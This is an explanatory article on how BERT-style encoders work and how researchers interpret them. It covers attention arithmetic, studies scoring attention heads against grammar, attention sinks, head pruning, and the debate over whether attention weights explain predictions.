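# Explaining BERT-style models with attention and probing, and the difficulty of explaining predictions of human behaviour

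## BERT-style models and what it means to explain one

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that converts text into lists of numbers called vectors. A simpler program can use these vectors to predict a label for the text, such as whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Google researchers released BERT in 2018, and many similar networks followed. All of them are transformers, networks that build up a representation of each word by mixing in information from other words. BERT is an encoder, which takes in the whole text at once, uses the words on both sides of each word, and outputs vectors. GPT is also a transformer, but it is a decoder, which produces text one word at a time and uses only the words to the left.

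Those vectors have no labels showing what they represent, so a classifier that uses them may predict very well while the people who built it cannot tell which feature of the text mattered. Researchers have mostly tackled this problem by inspecting attention weights, the numbers that govern the mixing, and by training small classifiers, known as probes, to see which properties of the text they can recover from the vectors. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the most productive years of early probing between 2016 and 2019. They also describe how transformers and BERT prompted a surge of work on visualising attention, followed by a dispute over whether attention explains anything.

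### One sentence through the model

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its training method with the sentence "my dog is hairy". A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, the units that the model works on, using a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word pieces. Each of these four words is a single token, but a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two, "flight" and "less". The software then adds a classification token, CLS, at the front and a separator token, SEP, at the end (written [CLS] and [SEP] in the literature). SEP also marks the border between two texts in the same input, such as a question and a passage. CLS doesn't represent a word. The model can use it to gather information about the whole text, and a classifier can take the CLS vector alone as its input.

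So four words make six tokens. Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that shows whether it belongs to the first or the second text. In BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original models, each vector has 768 numbers. At this stage, "dog" has the same vector in every sentence where it appears in that position.

Twelve layers then revise the six vectors, one layer after another. Within a layer, attention first mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. After each of these two steps, the layer adds the step's output to its input and rescales the sum, so a token's earlier vector persists alongside the information from attention. The revised vectors are the hidden vectors. There is one per token per layer, so this four-word sentence produces 72 vectors,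 or 55,296 numbers. BERT-Large has 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per vector and about 340 million adjustable parameters, compared with 110 million parameters in BERT-Base.

### What one attention head computes

The mixing happens in attention heads, which work side by side within a layer: 12 per layer in BERT-Base, 16 in BERT-Large. The design comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Each head multiplies every token's hidden vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, the token's query, key and value. In BERT-Base, as Bonino, Ghione and Cirrincione (2025), in *The Geometry of BERT*, set out, this step goes from 768 numbers to 64. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of a query, the head's output is

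softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every key, including its own, and divides each result by √d. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total of these powers, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

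A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. There are only three tokens. Each query and key has four numbers (so √d = 2), and each value has two. The query for "hairy" is (2, 0, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| is | (0, 2, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 2) |
| hairy | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 4) |

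The weights are e² = 7.39, e⁰ = 1 and e¹ = 2.72, each divided by their total, 11.11. The head's output for "hairy" is therefore 0.665 × (4, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 2) + 0.245 × (0, 4), or about (2.66, 1.16).

Without the division by 2, "dog" would have received a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.665. The effect grows with d, the number of entries in each vector. If the entries in a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With 64 entries, a score of 8 or −8 is therefore common, and the softmax gives nearly all the weight to one token. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the scores because they suspected that training stalls in that region as the gradients, which determine how each parameter is adjusted, become extremely small.

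When researchers write that "hairy" attends to "dog", they mean a weight like the 0.665 above. The weight is the share "dog" has in a mixture of values, so what "dog" contributes also depends on its own value. If that value were (0, 0), "dog" would contribute nothing at the same weight. Queries and keys come from different matrices, so "dog" may give "hairy" almost no weight in return.

In each layer, BERT-Base concatenates the outputs of its 12 heads (12 × 64 = 768) and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. It has 144 heads across all layers. The four-word sentence becomes six tokens, so each head computes 36 attention weights, for a total of 5,184. From the second layer on, the vector at the position of "dog" also contains information from the other words, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that word alone. Vaswani and colleagues remarked in 2017 that self-attention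 "could yield more interpretable models", since many heads seemed to follow the grammar or meaning of the sentence. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain predictions.

### Where the numbers come from

Pretraining sets the model's parameters using text without labels. Devlin and colleagues used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The model's main task was to guess hidden words. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the ones before it, but this does not work for a network that reads in both directions, because it could see the word it had to guess. So the procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and has the model predict those from the rest.

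Suppose the training procedure picks "hairy" in "my dog is hairy". Eight times in ten, the model receives "my dog is" followed by a mask token. One time in ten it receives a random word instead, as in "my dog is apple", and one time in ten the sentence is unchanged. The mask token never appears after pretraining, and this variation reduces the mismatch between pretraining and later use. Because any token might be wrong or need to be predicted, training also favours an informative vector for every token, not just the masked ones.

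In a second task, the model received two passages and used the CLS vector to predict whether the second really followed the first, which was true half the time. Devlin and colleagues thought the task useful because accuracy on one question-answering test fell from 88.4% to 84.9% without it. Later developers mostly disagreed and dropped the task.

Neither task involves parts of speech, sentiment or anything a person did after reading the text. Any such information in the vectors is a by-product of learning to guess words.

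### Fine-tuning and frozen vectors

Fine-tuning is one of two ways to get from a pretrained encoder to a prediction. The developer adds a classification layer on top of the CLS vector, then trains the new layer and all 110 million existing parameters on labelled examples. For a two-way label, the new layer needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. A few thousand labelled examples are typically enough, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because the model has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining.

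The alternative is to freeze the encoder, run the texts through it once, store the vectors and train a separate classifier on them. This takes less computation and can perform almost as well. Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on finding names of people, places and organisations in news text, scored by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed names and false alarms. Fine-tuned BERT-Base reached 96.4. Frozen vectors from the top four layers together reached 96.1, those from the last layer alone 94.9, and the starting vectors, before any mixing, 91.0. The frozen vectors' scores also depended on the classifier, a two-layer recurrent network with a good deal of learning capacity of its own. The result does not extend to every frozen vector, as Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without fine-tuning.

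The choice between fine-tuning the encoder and keeping its vectors frozen matters for explanation. Fine-tuning changes the hidden vectors and attention weights, so findings about the pretrained model may not hold for the fine-tuned one. With frozen vectors, the encoder stays the same and everything specific to the task is in the classifier on top. A probe also uses frozen vectors, but researchers build it to learn about the vectors rather than to use its predictions.

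### Relatives, and what encoders are for now

Most of the research in this field concerns BERT itself or a close relative. RoBERTa (2019) keeps BERT's architecture but drops the next-sentence task and, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), trains on roughly ten times more data, with larger batches and masks that change from pass to pass. ALBERT, from the same year, saves parameters by using one set of weights in all its layers. In ELECTRA, a small generator network fills the masked places with likely words, and the main model learns to detect which tokens are replacements instead of guessing the masked words. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, note that models of this type have a reputation for being better at classification and worse at document search.

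ModernBERT is the most thorough overhaul of BERT. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on 2 trillion tokens, masked 30% of them, and raised the maximum input from 512 tokens to 8,192. On GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, its base version averages 88.4, compared with 84.7 for BERT-Base. A token can attend to the whole text only in every third layer, and in the other layers it is limited to a window of 128 tokens. This matters for attention analysis because a missing link between two distant words in a long document may reflect the design rather than anything the model learned.

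Encoders are still widely used, though chatbots get more attention. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) counted 90 million downloads of BERT-Base in March 2025 alone. They also trained encoders and decoders of the same sizes on the same data, and found that the encoders were better at classification and search and the decoders were better at generating text. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder had further training on masked words. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) attributes the continued use of encoders in commercial systems to their low running costs and high quality for their size. Park and colleagues say encoders are used to find documents for a chatbot to draw on, filter the text on which developers train large models, and score outputs during reinforcement learning.

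Park and colleagues also found that the share of masked words affects the vectors. Models they trained with heavier masking spread their information over more dimensions, and did better at search but worse at classification. A finding about what BERT's vectors contain may well hold for its successors, but researchers have to test this.

### Three different things to explain

Suppose the owner of the hairy dog can no longer keep it and puts the sentence in an online advertisement. The website has fine-tuned BERT on thousands of such advertisements to predict whether a visitor who opens one will write to the owner. The model predicts that one visitor will not write, and the visitor doesn't. If someone then asks for an explanation, the request is ambiguous.

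An explanation could describe what the vectors contain, such as whether the hidden vector for "hairy" carries the information that the word is an adjective, or that it describes the dog. Researchers use probes to test this. For example, in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) wrote sentences on the pattern "the actor will see the chef", took frozen sentence vectors from ModernBERT and several other models, and trained simple classifiers that recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. They also distinguish between which concepts a vector encodes and how it arranges them, and designed their sentences so that there was little doubt about which concepts were encoded.

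Explaining a model can also mean explaining why it gave this output. The classifier may not rely on a property even if the vector contains it. To find out whether it does, one has to connect parts of the input or of the vectors to this prediction, for instance by deleting "hairy" and running the model again. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between attribution methods, which score how much each word contributed to a prediction, and probing, which examines what the hidden vectors encode.

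Most people who ask, though, will want to know why the visitor did not write. The visitor may have an allergy, the photograph may have been poor, or another owner may have replied first. Of these reasons, only the allergy has anything to do with the sentence. The model might rely heavily on "hairy" and still be right for a reason unrelated to hair. For example, owners who mention hair may tend to live far from town, where few visitors want to drive. A correct explanation of the model would then be that "hairy" lowered the prediction, but anyone who took this as an explanation of the visitor's behaviour would advise the owner to have the dog clipped, which would not help.

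### Faithful and plausible explanations

Even an explanation that is only about the model can be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model arrived at its output. Researchers had often conflated these two qualities, but an explanation can have either without the other.

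Their example is an imaginary system that highlights words in the input as the reasons for each prediction. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the rest, so they make better decisions. Yet the highlights have no connection with what the model computed, so better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness. Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do real harm when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

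They conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. The temptation to rely on human judgement is particularly strong for predictions about behaviour, because everybody has a ready story about why people act as they do. For example, a highlighted "hairy" looks right to anyone who has had to clean hair off a sofa.

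There is less agreement on what to test instead. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on one of three assumptions. Some researchers assume that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. This is a strong assumption, because different computations can produce identical answers. Others assume that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs if its outputs are similar, and check whether its explanations stay similar too. Tests that delete the highlighted words and check whether the prediction changes assume that each word contributes independently. The phrase "not hairy" casts doubt on this assumption, because "not" reverses the meaning of "hairy".

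Under standards like these, a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that critics would always find one, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must depart from it somewhere. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to use.

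## What BERT's attention heads attend to

Researchers can use attention weights to describe which tokens each head attends to, and whether the pattern is one a person can name, without claiming to explain why a classifier made a prediction. Several groups described BERT and related models this way in 2019, and some also removed heads to see the effect.

### Scoring heads against grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 heads of BERT-Base before any fine-tuning. To find out whether any head's attention matched grammatical relations, they used *Wall Street Journal* sentences that already had a dependency parse, a grammatical analysis in which every word but one depends on another word. In "she has gently brushed the hairy dog", "the" and "hairy" depend on "dog", and "dog" depends on "brushed" as its direct object. Linguists call the word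 that another word depends on its head, but "governing word" avoids confusion with attention heads.

Clark and colleagues scored the attention heads without any training. For each word, they took the other word that received the most weight from it as the attention head's prediction of the governing word. They also scored the opposite direction, from governing word to dependent. For the about 8% of words that were split into several tokens, they summed the weights going to those tokens and averaged the weights coming from them. They left out CLS and SEP, which made little difference to the accuracy of most heads.

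High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a head tracks a grammatical relation, because many relations have a nearly fixed word order. One head found the verb for particles (the "up" in "give up") 99.1% of the time, but always guessing the previous word was right 91.4% of the time. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the most accurate guess that always picks a word at the same distance. To find the verb for a direct object, that guess was the word two places to the left of the object, which is correct for "brushed the dog" but wrong for "brushed the hairy dog". It was right 40.0% of the time, while the tenth head in layer 8 was right 86.8% of the time.

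In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test on two larger models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-large. They used different sentences and ignored the direction of each link. They also tested a BERT-Large with random weights, a control that Clark and colleagues did not have for single heads. This control matters because both groups reported the best head for each relation, and the best of several hundred heads might score well by luck.

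| Relation | BERT-Base, best of 144 heads (Clark and colleagues) | Best fixed position | BERT-Large, best of 384 heads (Htut and colleagues) | Best fixed position | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner (the → dog) | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object (dog → brushed) | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Auxiliary (has → brushed) | 81.1 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 55.5 | 16.3 |
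| Adjective (hairy → dog) | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Subject (she → brushed) | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adverb (gently → brushed) | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The comparison with the random model rules out chance as an explanation for the match. The match is also far better than word order can explain for objects and determiners, but only five to nine points better for adjectives and adverbs. RoBERTa-large did worse than BERT-Large on every relation in the table, scoring 69.3% for objects.

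Neither group found a head that handles grammar in general. Clark and colleagues' best head overall picked the right governing word for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues also built a complete parse from each head by choosing the tree of links with the greatest total weight. These parses were only slightly better than a tree that links each word to its neighbour, even though only the head-based method was given the correct root of the sentence.

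Several heads together identify grammatical relations better than a single head does. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to weight all 144 heads, and it found the governing word for 61% of words, or 77% when the weighting could also depend on the words themselves. The same classifier reached only 30% on a BERT whose layers had random weights. BERT's attention therefore contains a good deal of grammatical information, but this information is spread over many heads, and extracting it takes a trained classifier.

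Heads can also capture relations of meaning. One head in layer 5 correctly linked a mention of a person or thing, such as "she", to an earlier mention of the same person or thing 65% of the time. Picking the nearest earlier mention with the same main word was right 52% of the time, and a simple set of hand-written rules was right 69% of the time.

Htut and colleagues, usually read as the sceptics, reported measurements that largely agree with those of Clark and colleagues, but they drew different conclusions. They doubted that inspecting attention weights directly would reveal much of what BERT-style models learn about grammar. Clark and colleagues considered it an important finding that a head had learned a grammatical relation, even if the model did not always use that head in a later task.

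### Why so much attention goes to SEP

Grammar accounts for a small part of BERT's attention. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the model, most of them 128 tokens long and each containing two SEP tokens. If attention were spread evenly, the two SEP tokens would together receive about 1.6% of it. In layers 6 to 10, they received more than half. Early layers attended heavily to CLS instead, and the last layers to full stops and commas.

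Clark and colleagues suggested that SEP works as a "no-op", a place where a head puts attention when its function does not apply. The layer 8 head that links objects to their verbs fits this idea, since words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP in that head. SEP does not seem to collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, because over 90% of its attention went to itself and the other SEP instead of broadly to the words. Clark and colleagues also measured how sensitive BERT's word predictions were to each attention weight. From layer 5 on, where attention to SEP becomes high, small changes in that attention made almost no difference. This supports the no-op explanation, but it does not show what would happen if the attention to SEP were removed entirely.

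A head needs such a place because its weights must sum to 1. If most of the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head has almost no effect. In the three-token example from the previous section, the head's output for "hairy" was (2.66, 1.16). Suppose a fourth token with value (0, 0) took 95% of the weight. The other three would share the remaining 5% in the same proportions as before, and the output would shrink to about (0.13, 0.06). Adding this output to the existing vector for "hairy" would change that vector very little.

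Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found this arrangement in BERT-Base while looking for the cause of a few extremely large numbers in the hidden vectors, which make it hard to store the model at lower precision. More than 97% of these numbers occurred at SEP, full stops and commas. They traced these numbers to an attention head that often put nearly all its weight on those tokens, whose value vectors were small. They argued that training pushes the numbers ever higher because the softmax can approach zero weight on the other tokens but never reach it. When they trained new BERT models with a softmax that can output exact zeros, the best settings reduced the largest number from 735 to about 20, and the model guessed masked words slightly better.

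Since 2023 researchers have studied the same phenomenon in chatbot-type models under the name "attention sink". The sink there is usually the first token. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Xiao and colleagues, who identified it in those models, also attributed it to the softmax, which must put the weight somewhere even when a query matches no key well. Two studies from 2026 are consistent with the idea that such heads are idle. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) found that the value vectors of sink tokens vary much less than those of other tokens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing the heads with the strongest sinks had the least effect on a test of general knowledge.

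An idle head can still matter to the model as a whole. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) presents the sink as a protection against over-mixing, in which repeated averaging would make the tokens' vectors too similar. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a rival account in which the sink carries information. In a small two-layer network, every token after a SEP attends to that SEP and picks up a common mark from its value. The second layer then uses the mark to find and average those tokens. This shows that a sink can carry information, but the small value vectors that Bondarenko and colleagues found suggest that BERT's does not, at least in the head they examined.

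How much attention special tokens such as SEP get seems to depend on the kind of text as well as the design of the model, which limits how far the SEP finding generalises. *An Exploratory Study on Code Attention in BERT* (2022) found very little attention to CLS and SEP when the input was program code. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found sinks in models that, like BERT, attend in both directions, so sinks do not depend on reading left to right.

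### Five recurring patterns

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, looked at BERT-Base after fine-tuning on seven tasks from the GLUE collection. If one draws a head's weights as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token attended to, the same few pictures keep turning up. Kovaleva and colleagues distinguished five:

- vertical stripes, mostly from attention to CLS and SEP
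- diagonals, from attention to the previous or next token
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where tokens attend within their own sentence of a pair
- heterogeneous grids, which vary with the input and have no fixed shape

They sorted about 400 grids by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and used it to estimate how common each pattern was. They considered the heterogeneous grids the most likely to reflect something linguistic. The share of these grids ranged from 32% on a task of recognising paraphrases to 61% on a task of spotting duplicate questions. Both figures are upper limits on the share that reflects something linguistic, since a grid without a fixed shape need not mean anything.

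Kovaleva and colleagues expected some of the stripes to fall on meaningful words, but fine-tuning increased attention to nouns, objects or negations such as "not" in only a few tasks, and the amounts were negligible next to those for CLS and SEP. When they looked for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates they found were diagonal heads. These words are often adjacent in English, so a head that always attends to the previous token will seem to follow grammar. Clark and colleagues guard against this mistake by comparing heads with a fixed-position baseline.

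*Telling BERT's full story* (2020) measured how much each original input token contributed to a head's output, instead of looking only at attention weights, and most of the stripes and diagonals faded. The hidden vectors already mix information from different words, so a sharp line in an attention plot can correspond to a broad mixture of input tokens.

### Switching heads off

Describing what a head attends to doesn't show whether the model needs it. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their attention weights with equal weights for all tokens, so the heads still passed on information but no longer favoured any token. On every task, disabling certain heads improved the results. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points across tasks, and disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a task of judging whether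 one sentence follows from another. Some of this is probably noise, because RTE is the smallest of the seven data sets and the best of 144 results is likely to look good by chance. But on RTE and the paraphrase task, disabling a random head also helped on average, which can't be explained by picking the best result.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from a BERT-Base model by setting their output to zero. The model was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Removing a single head usually changed accuracy little. When they kept only the best head in one layer and removed the other eleven, accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point, and the change was not statistically significant for any of the twelve layers.

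Michel and colleagues tested removing heads from all layers together. They ranked the heads by how sensitive the model's error was to each head's output, then removed the lowest-ranked heads first. BERT could lose about 40% of its heads without noticeable harm, but accuracy dropped sharply when more were removed, so many heads are dispensable only while others remain.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found that the heads that matter in a model that translates English into Russian are also the ones with a recognisable job. The model's encoder had 48 heads. Voita and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. This training closed 38 of the gates and lowered the model's score by 0.15 points on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The last heads to be removed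 were mainly those that attended to neighbouring words or followed particular grammatical relations. As the number of heads fell, some that had attended only to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well.

This result only partly holds for BERT. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) compared the heads that best survived pruning with Kovaleva and colleagues' five patterns. It found almost no correlation (0.015) between surviving and having a heterogeneous pattern. Many important heads were diagonal, which fits the translation model's heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. The evidence that grammatical heads are especially important to BERT is weaker.

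Nor can we tell from studying a finished model whether a head was needed earlier in training. To test this, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT-Base from scratch with a penalty on attention between grammatically linked words. They evaluated the models on BLiMP, a test in which a model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. After 100,000 training steps, the penalised models were right 67% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary models. In ordinary training, grammatical attention appeared abruptly, and BLiMP scores improved soon after.

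However, more grammatical attention was not better. Models that Chen and colleagues rewarded for it did no better on BLiMP and much worse at guessing masked words. Models that received the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps ended up slightly better at guessing masked words than ordinary ones. Among ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point, those with more grammatical attention were not more capable. The penalty is also imprecise, because it discourages the exchange of any information between the linked words. Still, the experiment is the best evidence that this kind of attention helps BERT learn grammar.

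### Newer encoders

Most of these findings concern models from 2018 and 2019, and newer work has updated them less than one might expect. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers published up to July 2025. BERT alone accounted for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 19% of the studies intervened on the model. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) also takes its attention weights from the original BERT-Base.

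There seems to be no head-by-head study of ModernBERT like Clark and colleagues' study of BERT. ModernBERT's base version has 264 heads, 12 in each of its 22 layers. Unlike BERT, it uses position directly when calculating attention weights, so heads that attend to the neighbouring word may develop differently. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) covers ModernBERT, but it trains a probe on the hidden vectors and does not examine attention weights.

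*Quantifying Meaning with SCAPE-T* (Khovansky and Mukhanov, 2026) uses attention only for description. It uses the attention weights of an unmodified BERT-Base to score how complex a text's meaning is. The score rises with the weight on CLS, and falls when tokens attend mostly to themselves or when heads duplicate each other. It rated a sentence from a technical article as more complex than one from a children's story 78.5% of the time, with word length balanced across the two sets. The best competing measure was almost 13 percentage points lower. Khovansky and Mukhanov take weight on CLS as a sign of meaning that belongs to the sentence as a whole, although the research on sinks suggests that some of it may be idle. The score can still be useful for ranking texts, and they state that it does not causally explain the model's predictions.

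### A matching head that the model can lose

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads that link a word evoking a situation to the participants in it, then tested whether disabling those heads reduced BERT's accuracy. They used 473 short sentences in which linguists had marked these links. In "He was becoming agitated", for instance, "agitated" evokes an emotion and "he" is the person who has it. The researchers excluded pairs of neighbouring words so that diagonal heads could not score well. Two of BERT's 144 heads gave the marked links an average weight of about 0.2, above the 99th percentile for all heads. Disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks.

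Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information, but their experiment does not quite show that. They disabled the two heads one at a time, so either could have supplied the information while the other was disabled. The information might also have reached the hidden vectors through an earlier layer, or the GLUE tasks might not require it. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) found similar overlap between heads in a text-generating model that had to transform the grammar of sentences. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and the model did not depend on any single one.

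A drop in accuracy after removing a head would not prove that the model relies on the relation the head matches, either. Chen and colleagues point out that a head may be vestigial, like a human tailbone. Such a head was useful early in training and is no longer needed, but it is so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage.

In some cases, a head that attends to the relevant word does also affect the model's performance. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed small text-generating models called Pythia through training and identified heads whose attention to a disambiguating word grew as the models got better at distinguishing the senses of an ambiguous word. Removing those heads made the models worse at the task.

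## Whether an attention weight explains a prediction

Before BERT, a text classifier with attention usually had a single attention layer just below the output. Researchers often shaded each word by its weight and presented the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these explanations were faithful, and started a dispute that continues today.

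Jain and Wallace argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should broadly agree with other measures of how much each word mattered, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction, because otherwise those weights would explain it equally well. They found that neither condition held consistently.

Their main results concern a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time in both directions and keeps a running summary. The hidden vector for each word can therefore contain information from any other word. One attention layer assigns each hidden vector a weight, and the classifier receives the weighted sum. The model produces only one set of weights per text, whereas BERT-Base has 144 attention heads.

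They trained such models on twelve tasks, including judging film reviews, finding tweets about bad reactions to drugs, and telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Others used hospital discharge summaries to identify diabetes or the type of anaemia. The rest were question answering and SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The average text length varied by task, from 8 tokens to more than 2,000.

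### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out scores measure how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted.

For each text, they ranked the words by attention and by each of these measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.37 means two rankings put 68.5% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

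| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

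(Ranges cover the different labels within a task.)

The last column is for a simpler model without the recurrent network, in which each word's hidden vector depends on that word alone. Attention agreed with the gradient much better in this model. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network weakened the agreement because it mixes information from many words into each hidden vector. A heat map then displays the attention weight on each vector as if it belonged to a single word.

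Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, so the arbitrary order of dozens of unimportant words could lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the same noise should have affected the gradient and leave-one-out rankings. Those two rankings agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that attention agrees with the other measures on the few most important words.

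In *Attention is not not Explanation*, the best-known reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found these correlation experiments convincing. The result is still weaker than the title *Attention is not Explanation* suggests. Jain and Wallace didn't regard gradients or leave-one-out scores as the true measure of importance, and they admitted that how much agreement to require is subjective.

### Different weights, same prediction

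Jain and Wallace tested the premise about different weights by changing only the attention weights in each trained model, leaving its hidden vectors fixed. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and took the median change in the prediction. In many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had originally held most of the weight. In one negative film review, for example, the most heavily weighted word was "waste", and the model's predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01. Shuffling the weights typically changed this probability by 0.006.

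They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the prediction.

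Diabetes was an exception. When the model predicted that a patient was diabetic, changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary were enough to identify the diagnosis.

Some arithmetic shows why a recurrent model tolerates such changes. The classifier's output depends on a weighted sum of hidden vectors, which is equivalent to averaging the vectors' individual scores with the same weights. Suppose the text is "what a waste", with weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and that a score below zero favours the label "negative". In the simpler model, "what" and "a" might score 0 and "waste" −4.6. The weighted average is then −4.14, which gives a probability of 0.016 that the review is positive. If "what" and "waste" swap weights, the average becomes −0.23 and the probability rises to 0.44.

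In a recurrent model, the vectors for "what" and "a" also contain information about "waste", so the three scores might be −4.0, −4.2 and −4.6. The same swap then raises the probability only from 0.010 to 0.017, a change within Jain and Wallace's limit. After the swap, a heat map would highlight "what", although the information still came from "waste".

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the model would never produce the adversarial weights. The model computes its weights with components trained together with the rest of the network, while Jain and Wallace supplied new weights from outside, separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to a single score, so many sets of weights can give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide an explanation even if it is not the only one. Jain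 and Wallace had themselves mentioned that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the model and that a prediction might have several plausible explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests for recurrent models on six of the two-label tasks. They first fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the model to see whether it needed attention. On the two news-topic tasks, F1 fell by less than one point. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it," and dropped those two tasks from the later comparisons.

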